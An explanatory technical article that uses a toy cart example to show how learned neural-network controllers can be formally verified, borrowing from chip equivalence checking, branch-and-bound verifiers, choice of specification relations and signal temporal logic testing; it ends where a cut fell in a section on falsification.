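# Verifying learned controllers whose implementation cannot be read

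## How a chip is checked in two stages, and what a learned controller lacks

A controller is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. A cruise control reads a car's speed and sets the throttle, and an autopilot reads airspeed and attitude and moves the control surfaces. Engineers have long written such functions by hand, as formulas or lookup tables. They now also train them, using an algorithm that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network performs well on examples or in simulated runs. Machine-learning researchers call the trained function a policy. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, name aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields that use neural networks as controllers. To verify a policy is to prove that, on every permitted input, it meets a specification,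 which is a precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour. This is difficult because nobody can look at the weights of a realistic network and see what rule they implement.

Chip designers face a similar difficulty, because a finished chip design is a mass of logic gates that nobody reads. They instead test a description that people can read, and then prove that the circuit generated from it computes the same function.

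### From a readable description to a netlist

Designers describe a digital chip at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The description names the registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and gives the logic that computes each new value from the old ones. This logic is written with operators and if-then-else constructs familiar to programmers. For example, the logic for an output f with three one-bit inputs might be f = ab + ac, where ab means "a and b" and the plus sign means "or". Another engineer can read that line and check it against what the chip is supposed to do.

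The team then simulates the description. A test program generates inputs, runs the description on them and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The team can measure which lines and planned scenarios the tests exercised, but it cannot run every input, so it checks only a sample of the design's behaviour and must use judgement about the rest.

Once the team is satisfied with the test results, a synthesis program translates the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. The program also looks for smaller circuits. For the line above, it might produce g = a(b + c), which needs two gates instead of three. Other programs then rewrite the netlist to make it faster, add test circuitry or fit it onto the silicon, and engineers sometimes patch it by hand late in the project. Any of these steps can introduce an error. *Exploring In-Synthesis Verification of Hardware*,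 from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), notes that the mainstream tools for FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure) have not been formally proven correct and that surveys have found them buggy.

Teams used to guard against such errors by rerunning the old tests on the netlist, which is slow and catches only errors that the tests trigger. Equivalence checking instead proves that two implementations give the same output on every allowed input. The UW PLSE post sketches an example from its author's internship at Intel, in which the hardware adds four numbers and a one-line Python function serves as the readable model. The proof must show that the two agree for all values of the four numbers and at all times.

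### Proving that two circuits agree

*Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction, called a miter. The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ. If the circuits have several outputs, an OR gate combines the results. The miter then outputs 1 exactly when the two designs disagree, so they are equivalent if and only if it can never output 1.

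A SAT solver can answer that question. It takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds an assignment that makes it true or proves that none exists. To build the formula, the checker assigns a variable to every wire and encodes each gate as a few clauses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this encoding in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. For a gate p = ab, the clauses amount to "if p then a", "if p then b" and "if a and b then p". The miter of f = ab + ac and g = a(b + c) has three inputs and six gates, so its formula has nine variables. It has twenty clauses, including a final one that requires the miter to output 1.

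No assignment satisfies all twenty. If a = 0, both circuits output 0, so the XOR gives 0. If a = 1, both circuits reduce to b + c, so the XOR gives 0 again. The solver therefore reports "unsatisfiable", which here means that the circuits are equivalent. This result covers all eight inputs, even though nobody ran them one by one.

Suppose the synthesis program emits a faulty circuit, g = a(b XOR c). XOR and OR agree unless both of their inputs are 1, so the circuits differ on only one of the eight possible inputs, a = b = c = 1, where f is 1 and g is 0. The solver returns that assignment as a counterexample, a concrete input on which the required property fails, and an engineer can replay it in simulation. The solver's answer can be checked whether or not it finds a counterexample. One solver in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests any distinguishing input against the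 original clauses. When it finds none, it logs the clauses it derives until it reaches the empty clause, which marks a contradiction. A separate program can replay such a log to check the result.

With three inputs, eight tests would also have found the bug. If a is instead the AND of thirty control signals, the circuit has 32 inputs, and the bug shows on one pattern out of 2³², about 4.3 billion. A million uniformly random tests would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it. The problem is hardly any more difficult for the solver, because the outputs can differ only if a = 1, which immediately forces all thirty signals to 1, and the values of b and c follow. Verification engineers know this weakness of random tests and steer them towards corner cases, but this helps only with the cases somebody thought of.

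Equivalence checking still takes a lot of computation. Industrial tools rarely give a solver the whole miter at once. Chen and colleagues explain that these tools run random inputs through both circuits, identify internal wires that always carried the same value, and then prove these candidate pairs equal one at a time, from the inputs towards the outputs. Merging each proved pair into a single wire shrinks the remaining problem. The method depends on finding matching wires, and Zhu and colleagues point out that aggressive synthesis makes them harder to recognize. It also works poorly on arithmetic circuits, where a solver can deduce little from a partial assignment because of long chains of XOR gates. Chen and colleagues report that SAT solvers could not prove two 16-bit multipliers equal on their middle output in 12 hours.

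A technique called exact probability-based simulation did it in 4 minutes. In effect, it packs each input's column of the truth table into one long word of bits and runs the whole words through the gates. With three inputs, the words are eight bits long and, in decimal, a is 85, b is 51 and c is 15. The correct circuit outputs 21 and the buggy one outputs 20, and the one bit that differs belongs to the row a = b = c = 1. The word doubles in length with each additional input. On an industrial miter with 48 candidate pairs, simulation resolved ten pairs that the SAT solver could not, and the SAT solver resolved sixteen that simulation could not, with a limit of one hour. Chen and colleagues therefore built a tool that chooses between the two methods.

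When a design has registers, its outputs can depend on earlier inputs. If both designs have the same registers, a checker can cut the circuits there and treat each stored value as an extra input and each new value as an extra output. This reduces the problem to comparing circuits without memory. If the registers differ, the proof has to cover every time step. The UW PLSE post describes a proof by induction, which shows that the two designs agree at time 0 and that if they agree at time n, they also agree at time n + 1.

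An equivalence proof cannot show that the description itself is right. If the designer wrote ab + ac but meant something else, the proof still succeeds and the chip is wrong. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who design custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The company sells verification tools, and its survey does not establish a cause. It lists firmware, power, clocking and security problems alongside logic errors, which remain a major reason for a second manufacturing run. Across its 604 participants, the survey found that verification takes about half of project time. Most of the trouble seems to be in deciding whether the description specifies the right behaviour, rather than in the translation that the equivalence proof checks.

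### A learned controller and the system it steers

The system that a controller steers, together with the equations that model it, is the plant. A plant small enough for hand calculation will serve as the running example. Its state is one number x, say the position of a cart on a track that runs from −1 to 1, and time advances in steps. With x′ for the state one step later and u for the action,

x′ = 1.2x + u.

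Without control, the cart drifts outwards. From 0.5 it moves to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.0368, which is off the track. An engineer's hand-written rule, u = −x, turns the equation into x′ = 0.2x, so every step removes four fifths of the error. This readable rule is the reference against which people compare the network.

The network is

n(x) = −0.9 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a neural network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Most nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add the results. Others apply an activation function. A very popular one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs 0 for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. In the example, at most one ReLU has a nonzero output at a time. To the left of the centre, n(x) = −x, the same as the reference.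 To the right, n(x) = −0.9x, so the network pushes 10% too weakly and the next state is 0.3x instead of the reference's 0.2x. A cart that starts at 1 moves to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027.

This network was deliberately made small enough for anyone to read, but networks not much larger can't be understood this way. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That is tiny by current machine learning standards, yet every neuron can be on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and each combination that occurs has its own linear formula.

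A controller and its plant form a closed loop, because the action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop as x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)δ, where F describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how the action u(x) enters, ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of the step. The cart fits this form with F(x) = 0.2x, B = 1, δ = 1 and no disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues call such a system safe if, from every permitted starting state, it reaches a goal set within the time horizon and never enters an unsafe state on the way. A closed-loop check tests for a property like this. An open-loop check covers one pass from input to output, which is the kind of check that general-purpose neural-network verifiers perform.

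### How a neural-network verifier answers a query

A query has a precondition, which fixes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. For example, a query can require that for every x in [−1, 1], the next state 1.2x + n(x) is at most 0.4. One step of the plant is just another sum, so the verifier can treat it as an extra layer of the network, and the query stays open-loop.

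As with the miter, the specification in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on describes a counterexample, here an x in [−1, 1] whose next state exceeds 0.4. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds. But the inputs are now real numbers, and there are infinitely many of them, so the verifier works on sets of inputs and computes bounds on the possible outputs.

Interval arithmetic gives the crudest bounds. Over the whole track, 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Taking the largest possible contribution from each term gives an upper bound of 1.2 − 0 + 1 = 2.2 on the next state. This bound is correct but far too high, because 1.2x is largest at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) is largest at x = −1, and the cart cannot be at both positions at once. Albarghouthi attributes the looseness to the fact that intervals do not capture how quantities depend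 on one another.

Linear bounds keep part of the dependence. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is "unstable", and the verifier encloses its bent graph between straight lines. Above runs the chord between the two ends of the graph. Below runs a line through the origin with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out. For the query, the verifier needs the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), which is (1 − x)/2. The next state is then at most

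1.2x − 0.9αx + (1 − x)/2 = (0.7 − 0.9α)x + 0.5.

With α = 1, the largest value on the track is 0.7. With α = 7/9, the slope is zero and the bound falls to 0.5. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use gradient methods to search for the tightest one without risking a false proof, but even the tightest bound is too loose to establish 0.4.

The verifier now splits the problem, either by cutting the box of inputs or by picking an unstable ReLU and treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Here both methods give a split at x = 0. On the right half, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the next state is exactly 0.3x, which cannot exceed 0.3. On the left half, the next state is 0.2x, which is never positive. Both cases satisfy the query and together they cover the track, so the property is proved.

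| Method | Upper bound on the next state |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on [−1, 1] | 2.2 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.7 |
| Linear bounds, α = 7/9 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds after a split at x = 0 | 0.3 (the true maximum) |

Splitting can also make the crude method precise enough, but it takes more cuts. With interval arithmetic alone, one cut at 0 still leaves a bound of 1.2 on the right half, and the verifier has to divide that half into nine equal pieces before every bound is down to 0.4.

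If the query had asked for at most 0.25, the same search would have found a counterexample. The bound on the right half is 0.3, at x = 1. The verifier runs the network there, gets a next state of 0.3, and returns x = 1 as the counterexample. It has to run the network because a bound can exceed the limit even when no real state does. Over the whole track, for example, the linear bound was 0.5, but no cart went past the limit of 0.4. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such cases false alarms and describes splitting as the way to remove them.

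This procedure is called branch and bound, and most current verifiers use some form of it. Each split fixes one more ReLU or halves one more box, so the cases form a tree. The original query has a counterexample if and only if at least one case does. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the tree can grow exponentially. Much of the research concerns which neuron to split next. Graphics processors speed up the search by computing the bounds for many cases in parallel. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, placed first in the 2025 competition.

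A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. On the first query it yields 2.2, so the verifier can only report "unknown". With splitting, a verifier for ReLU networks can be both sound and complete. SobolBox, another competitor in 2025, samples inputs, refines the extreme values it finds, and reports "unsatisfiable" if it finds no violation. Its developer labels that verdict high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox would count as simulation in the chip flow.

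*Counterexample Guided Branching* classes the exact problem as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a ReLU network. One output reaches 1 on an input of zeros and ones only if the formula is true there, and a second output turns positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that settles such queries is solving SAT problems, and by the same construction it could check the miter above. Neural-network verification is therefore at least as hard as equivalence checking in the worst case. On ACAS Xu, the original verification times ran from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds per instance for those networks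 in 2025.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Manino built his benchmark, whose answers are known, to catch them. Every query in another benchmark, SoundnessBench, has a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof probably exposes a fault in the verifier. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and subtract 150 for a wrong one. A proof from a sound method is strong evidence about a network, but somewhat weaker than the definition of soundness suggests, because the definition applies to the algorithm and the code may not implement it correctly.

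### What the chip flow has and training lacks

Even with a verifier, the second stage of the chip flow cannot be applied unchanged to a learned controller, for reasons that have little to do with computing power. Applying it would mean putting the reference in place of the RTL description and the network in place of the netlist, then using the verifier to search for an input on which they differ.

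Synthesis begins with a source that people can read, and every later version of the circuit is supposed to preserve its meaning. Training begins with data or simulated experience, a score to improve and arbitrary initial weights, but never produces a statement of the rule. Albarghouthi considers a proof of full functional correctness unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats or translating English because nobody can define them mathematically, which is why people train networks for them. Control tasks are often easier to define. "Stay on the track" has an exact meaning, and an older controller may exist. But the network n did not come from u = −x by steps that preserve meaning, so somebody has to choose the reference afterwards and defend the choice.

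The goal in the chip flow is also exact equality, so a single input on which the outputs differ is a bug. In the cart example, the reference commands −0.5 at x = 0.5 and the network commands −0.45, so a checker reports "not equivalent" and gives a correct counterexample. That counterexample isn't useful, because the network still brings the cart back to the centre. Albarghouthi similarly observes that a smaller image classifier is highly unlikely in practice to agree with the one it replaces on every possible input. A network that did match the old controller everywhere would offer little beyond speed or size. The comparison therefore needs a weaker relation, such as a bounded difference or membership in a set of safe actions. Exact equality remains a natural goal mainly in special cases, such as controllers that researchers train directly as circuits.

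The last difference is that whether n is an acceptable controller depends on the plant, the machine it controls, while ab + ac equals a(b + c) whatever machine the chip ends up in. If only the 1.2 in the cart's equation changes, to 1.95, the reference still works, since x′ = 0.95x and the cart creeps back to the centre. The network still differs from the reference by at most 0.1, but with the network in control, the next state on the right half of the track is now 1.05x, so a cart that starts at 1 leaves the track in one step. A safety proof for a controller is therefore also a proof about an equation, and that equation is a model that somebody measured or assumed.

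## Choosing the reference and stating what must match

Verifying a learned controller starts with choosing a reference and stating how closely the network must match it. In place of a readable design, the verifier can use an older controller, an envelope of safe actions, a surrogate extracted from the network, or a property alone, which needs no reference. These options differ in how much work they take to write and in what a successful check proves.

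### What can stand in for the readable design

When a network replaces a controller that already works, the older controller is available as a reference. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate a model predictive controller that kept a car in its lane by solving an optimisation problem at every step to find the steering angle. An older controller like this is already written, but it must be given to a solver as a formula, and an optimisation routine is hard to translate into one. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared the imitating networks with one another, not with the original controller.

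The reference can also be a network. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) compares a large network with a compressed version of it. If such a check succeeds, the new controller behaves almost like the old one. The old controller's test record and service history then count as evidence for the new one, but any faults carry over too.

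An envelope is a rule that gives, for each state, the set of actions proved safe there. It requires a model of the plant and a safety argument, so it usually takes the most work of the four to write. For the cart, one envelope is "push towards zero with a strength between 0.5|x| and |x|". To the right of the centre, this permits any action from −x to −0.5x, so the next state, 1.2x + u, lies between 0.2x and 0.7x. The left side is the mirror image. Every permitted action therefore brings the cart at least 30% closer to the centre without crossing it. The argument doesn't depend on a particular network, so it covers any controller that stays inside the envelope, including a retrained one.

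Older controllers can also supply sets of permitted actions, which takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, do this for networks that run parts of computer systems, such as Pensieve, which picks the bitrate of a streamed video. Their tool takes logged decisions of several older algorithms and groups similar situations into boxes of inputs. For each box, the specification permits every action that any of the algorithms took there in the logs. Using several algorithms keeps the specification from reproducing the flaws of any single one, and nobody has to read their source code or run them again. But nobody has proved that the logged actions are safe, and the boxes also cover inputs that never appeared in the logs. Chaudhary and colleagues treat the results as guidance, not as strict requirements.

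A surrogate is a readable program or decision tree trained to imitate the network. Making one requires only the ability to run the network, so it is an option even if the controller has no predecessor. But because the surrogate comes from the network, agreement between the two shows only that the surrogate describes the network accurately, not that either is any good. A person or a verifier still has to examine the surrogate. For the cart, u = −0.95x would do, since it never differs from the network by more than 0.05. Under the surrogate, the next state is 0.25x, which is at most 0.25 on the track, so under the network it is at most 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3.

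The remaining option is to state a property and check the network against it directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the network. In Albarghouthi's example from aircraft collision avoidance, the network should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. A single property like this is short and needs no predecessor to compare against. It suits the many tasks for which, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a full functional specification is impractical or impossible.

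Finding enough properties is difficult. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that people can hardly label any particular bitrate "incorrect" given the network conditions and the buffered video, and that earlier hand-written specifications dealt with extreme cases. A successful check establishes only that the controller has the listed properties.

Some properties compare the network with itself on different inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, note that a network for adaptive cruise control should not change its action drastically when its inputs barely change. Global robustness formalizes this by requiring that any two permitted inputs within one given distance of each other produce outputs within another given distance. The cart's network has this property, because moving the cart by 0.1 never changes the action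 by more than 0.1.

Other properties concern behaviour over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the temporal logics that roboticists use to write these properties, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the cart, we might require that it always stays on the track and comes within 0.1 of the centre at some point in the first two steps. Both properties hold in the example, but proving them requires reasoning about the closed loop.

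### Writing each relation as a query

An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with arithmetic, so its variables can also be real numbers. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use one to compare two networks, f and f′. They encode y = f(x) as one formula, y′ = f′(x) as another, and a violation of the chosen relation between y and y′ as a third. Together, the three formulas describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" again means the relation holds on every permitted input.

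For the cart, only the third formula depends on the relation, and the first two stay the same. The state satisfies −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Each ReLU is written as two cases, so h = ReLU(z) becomes "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". The network's action is u = −0.9 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the reference's action is v = −x.

Strict equality requires f(x) = f′(x) for every permitted x, so the query adds

u ≠ v.

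The solver can satisfy this with the familiar counterexample x = 0.5, so the network is not equal to the reference.

ε-equivalence requires the outputs to differ by at most ε, and the query adds

u − v > ε or v − u > ε.

The two actions are equal to the left of the centre and differ by 0.1x to the right. The query is unsatisfiable with ε = 0.1, so the network is ε-equivalent to the reference.

Comparing controllers with several outputs also requires a norm, a rule for combining the differences into one number. If two controllers differ by 0.1 in steering and 0.05 in throttle, the L₁ norm adds the differences and gives 0.15, the L₂ norm gives their Euclidean length, about 0.11, and the L∞ norm takes the largest, 0.1. The L∞ norm is often the easiest to interpret for a controller, because a limit on it applies to the difference in each actuator command separately.

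Some controllers instead score a fixed list of actions and take the one with the highest score. For these, the natural relation is agreement on the top-ranked action, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues call argmax equivalence and others call top-1 equivalence. Suppose the cart could only push right, with score u, or push left, with score −u, and pushes right if the scores tie. The query then adds

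(u ≥ 0 and v < 0) or (u < 0 and v ≥ 0).

This is unsatisfiable, because the network and the reference always push in the same direction.

ε-equivalence does not imply agreement on the top action, and agreement does not imply ε-equivalence for any useful ε. Among the small classifiers that Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested, one pair stayed within 5 of each other in the L₁ norm on every input and still picked different classes on at least one. The link between the relations is the lead of the top score over the runner-up. If each score moves by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most 2ε, so two ε-equivalent networks agree wherever the reference's lead exceeds 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same margin to carry a robustness proof from a pruned network, from which somebody has removed redundant weights, back to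 the original.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. It considers agreement on the top choice typically impossible to prove over a large part of the input space, because pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere. Its alternative, δ-top-1 equivalence, requires agreement only where the reference gives its top choice a confidence of at least δ. A confidence of 90% implies a lead of at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, over every other score, and a solver can handle that condition as a linear inequality. The relation is deliberately one-sided, since only the reference has to meet the confidence threshold.

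Refinement requires every action of the network to lie in the envelope. For the cart, the query adds

x ≥ 0 and (u < −x or u > −0.5x), or x < 0 and (u > −x or u < −0.5x).

On the right, the network's action is −0.9x, which lies inside the permitted range. On the left, it is −x, the strongest push the envelope allows. The query is unsatisfiable, so the network refines the envelope.

To check a property, the query asks for an input that satisfies P and an output that violates Q. For "the next state is on the track", it adds

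1.2x + u > 1 or 1.2x + u < −1.

This is also unsatisfiable because the next state always lies between −0.2 and 0.3. Global robustness requires two copies of the network, each with its own input.

Until recently, the standard query language, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network per query. To compare two networks, people merged them into a single file, so the solver checked a different file from the ones that would run. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets a query declare several networks and specify that two of them are the same file, or that they share a structure but differ in their weights, as they do after retraining. A solver can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other.

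In the new version, whoever writes a query must also specify whether its numbers are real or floating-point, the rounded values computers use. This choice can change the verdict even for the cart. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define ε-equivalence with "less than ε", where the definition above has "at most ε". Over the real numbers, the two actions differ by exactly 0.1 at x = 1, so under their definition the cart's network fails for ε = 0.1. But in double-precision arithmetic, the difference is computed as 0.09999999999999998, so an engineer who replays the counterexample finds no violation. Choosing an ε with some slack is safer, because the answer then does not depend on the last digit.

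Changing the relation does not make the worst case easier. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks, just like finding a violation of an ordinary property. In their proof, they take a network and a property and build a second network that differs from the first by at least ε exactly when some input meets the property's conditions. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues showed the same for agreement on the top choice.

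### Why exact equality is usually the wrong demand

In the lane-keeping experiment, Eleftheriadis and colleagues checked whether three versions of the same network, trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data, gave equal outputs. For each pair, the solver took about two seconds to find an input on which the outputs differed. These answers were correct but useless, because further training is supposed to change the outputs.

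Eleftheriadis and colleagues then asked whether the outputs ever differed by 0.5 or more, and none of the three queries finished within ten minutes. The outputs are steering angles between −1.04 and 1.04 radians, so even a proof would have allowed the versions to disagree by almost 29 degrees, which is surely too much for keeping a car in its lane. The experiments ran on a laptop with a general-purpose solver, and specialised tools have since done better. But proving a relation is typically harder than refuting it, because a proof has to cover every input and a refutation needs only one. In another test, they changed one of the 7,960 weights in an image classifier, and the solver took 30 seconds to prove that the two versions were close. When they changed two weights, it ran out of time.

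Equality is also the wrong goal because people often train a network to outperform its reference. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the older algorithms in computer systems as reliable but often weaker on average than the networks that replace them. They think a network should copy some of the reference's behaviour and avoid the rest.

Two implementations should match exactly when they are supposed to compute the same function, for example after a tool has translated a network. *EquivFusion* (2026) compares a specification written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with the synthesised netlist of a Verilog implementation. The solver proved the two equivalent with 8-bit inputs and outputs. With 32-bit outputs, a mismatch in precision made them differ, and the counterexample reflected a real discrepancy. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies rewrite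 rules to the operation graphs of two implementations of a large model to check whether they are equivalent.

### How a weak relation lets a bad controller pass

If equality is too strict, loosening the relation until the proof succeeds can let unsafe controllers pass. For example, u = −0.1x pushes in the same direction as the reference everywhere, so it satisfies a relation that requires only agreement on direction. But the next state is then 1.1x, and a cart at 0.95 leaves the track in one step.

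A large ε has the same effect. With ε = 1, a controller that does nothing passes, since the reference never commands more than 1. The plant determines how large ε can safely be. Under the reference, the next state is 0.2x, and an ε-equivalent controller can add at most ε to its size. The cart therefore stays on the track if 0.2 + ε ≤ 1, or ε ≤ 0.8. If the 1.2 in the cart's equation were 1.95, the condition would be 0.95 + ε ≤ 1, or ε ≤ 0.05.

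The cart may also need to settle at the centre, and ε-equivalence with ε = 0.1 guarantees only that it stays on the track. At x = 0.05, the reference commands −0.05, so a controller within 0.1 of it may command +0.05, which pushes the cart away from the centre. In the worst case, such a controller holds the cart at 0.125 forever, because 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.125. The envelope guarantees that the cart settles, because its permitted range narrows as the cart approaches the centre.

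Tolerances also add up over a series of updates. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalence need not be transitive, since f can be close to g and g close to h while f and h are further apart. Suppose a team replaces −x with −0.9x, then with −0.8x, and so on, and checks each version only against the previous one. Every check passes with ε = 0.1, but the ninth update is −0.1x, the controller that drives the cart off the track. The team should therefore also check each new version against the original reference.

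Bare properties are especially easy to satisfy with a useless controller. The rule u = 1 − 1.2x puts the cart at the end of the track on every step, which still satisfies "the next state is on the track". A controller that always outputs zero is perfectly robust because its action never changes.

A property can even hold because no input satisfies its precondition. If somebody swaps the bounds and writes 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, for example, every query comes back unsatisfiable. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found many cases like this among automatically generated specifications for ordinary programs. Houdini had the highest share of verified specifications of any generator, but in 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Many other verified specifications accepted wrong outputs as well as right ones. Specifications for controllers can fail in the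 same way. Two simple precautions are to use the solver to check that the precondition alone is satisfiable and to run the full check on a controller that is known to be bad.

### Which relation to use

The table lists a relation for each of several common situations, along with what a team needs to settle before the proof is worth attempting. More than one row can apply. For example, a team that retrains a controller might require the new version both to refine an envelope and to stay within ε of the original.

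| Situation | Relation to prove | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has translated or recompiled a finished network | Strict equality | The number format on both sides |
| A new network replaces a trusted controller with continuous outputs | ε-equivalence to the original | An ε derived from the plant |
| A new network replaces a trusted controller that picks from a list of actions | Agreement on the top-ranked action, perhaps only where the reference is confident | The confidence threshold and a rule for ties |
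| Several actions are acceptable in each state, or the network should outperform its predecessor | Refinement of an envelope | A safety proof for the envelope itself |
| No earlier controller exists, and people need to understand the network's rule | ε-equivalence to a surrogate, or agreement with it on the top action | A separate check of the surrogate |
| People can name only particular behaviours that the controller must show or avoid | Satisfaction of each property | Whether a useless controller would also pass |

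## Testing the specification and the controller in simulation

A chip team simulates its readable description before it proves anything about the netlist, and a team with a learned controller can work in the same order. The team writes the requirement in a logic that a program can evaluate, simulates the reference to check whether the requirement captures what people meant, and then simulates the network under the same requirement. If the reference is an envelope, any simple controller that stays inside it can be simulated in its place. Simulation usually takes far less work than a proof, and it can expose a mistaken requirement before the team tries to prove that the network meets it.

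### Writing the requirement and scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the temporal operators to inequalities on measured quantities and gives each operator a window of time. With a window of steps 0 to 2, the earlier requirement is that the cart is always on the track and is within 0.1 of the centre at some step.

STL also gives every run a robustness score, which measures how far the run is from violating the requirement and is negative if the run violates it. An inequality scores its margin, so |x| ≤ 1 scores 1 − |x|. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, since a single violation is enough to break it, and "eventually" takes the highest. For "p until q", the program computes the lower of q's score and p's lowest score so far at each moment when q could take over, then keeps the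 highest result.

Here is the cart under the network n, starting at 0.9:

| Step | Position | Margin to the end of the track | Margin for "within 0.1 of the centre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.919 | 0.019 |

The "always" part scores 0.1, the lowest margin in its column, and the "eventually" part scores 0.019, the highest in its column. The whole requirement gets the lower score, 0.019, so the network passes narrowly. From the same start, the reference moves the cart to 0.18 and then 0.036, and scores 0.064.

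Running the reference first helps to distinguish a bad requirement from a bad controller. If somebody had written "always within 0.1 of the centre", the reference would score −0.8, and since people already trust the reference, the requirement would be more likely to be wrong. The team also runs a bad controller to check that the requirement isn't too weak. The rule u = −0.2x holds the cart exactly where it starts, so it passes "always on the track" with a score of 0.1 but fails the "eventually" part with −0.8. This shows that the requirement needs both parts.

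Runs that pass narrowly are also worth inspecting, because they can reveal gaps in the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and fails with a score of −0.21. With full throttle early on and none later, it peaks at 119.6 during the 20 seconds and passes with a score of +0.42, but it exceeds 120 shortly afterward. A team that had meant "never above 120" would learn from this second run that its requirement has a gap.

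High scores can also mislead. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for a yearly competition between testing tools. For the same car, one requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The requirement is also met whenever the engine does not stay below 3,000, so a run that revs it to 3,500 scores at least 500 without testing the speed limit. The team should therefore count the runs in which the "if" condition held.

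The competition also includes a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Whenever the magnet is outside a small range around its target, it must return to that range within two seconds and stay there for one second. The one-second condition is needed because a magnet that swings straight through the target would satisfy "eventually" alone.

Some requirements are impossible to meet. Ghosh (2019), in *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a tool that finds the conflicting parts of such a requirement and proposes a looser version. In one example, a quadrotor could not reach its goal without crossing a boundary, and the tool's repair allowed it to cross. A person still has to decide whether the boundary or the goal matters more.

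### Random runs and guided search

The simplest way to test the network is to draw starting states and disturbances at random, simulate each run and check its score. Falsification searches for the run with the lowest score, using the scores of earlier runs to choose what to simulate next. If the lowest score it finds is negative, that run is a counterexample.

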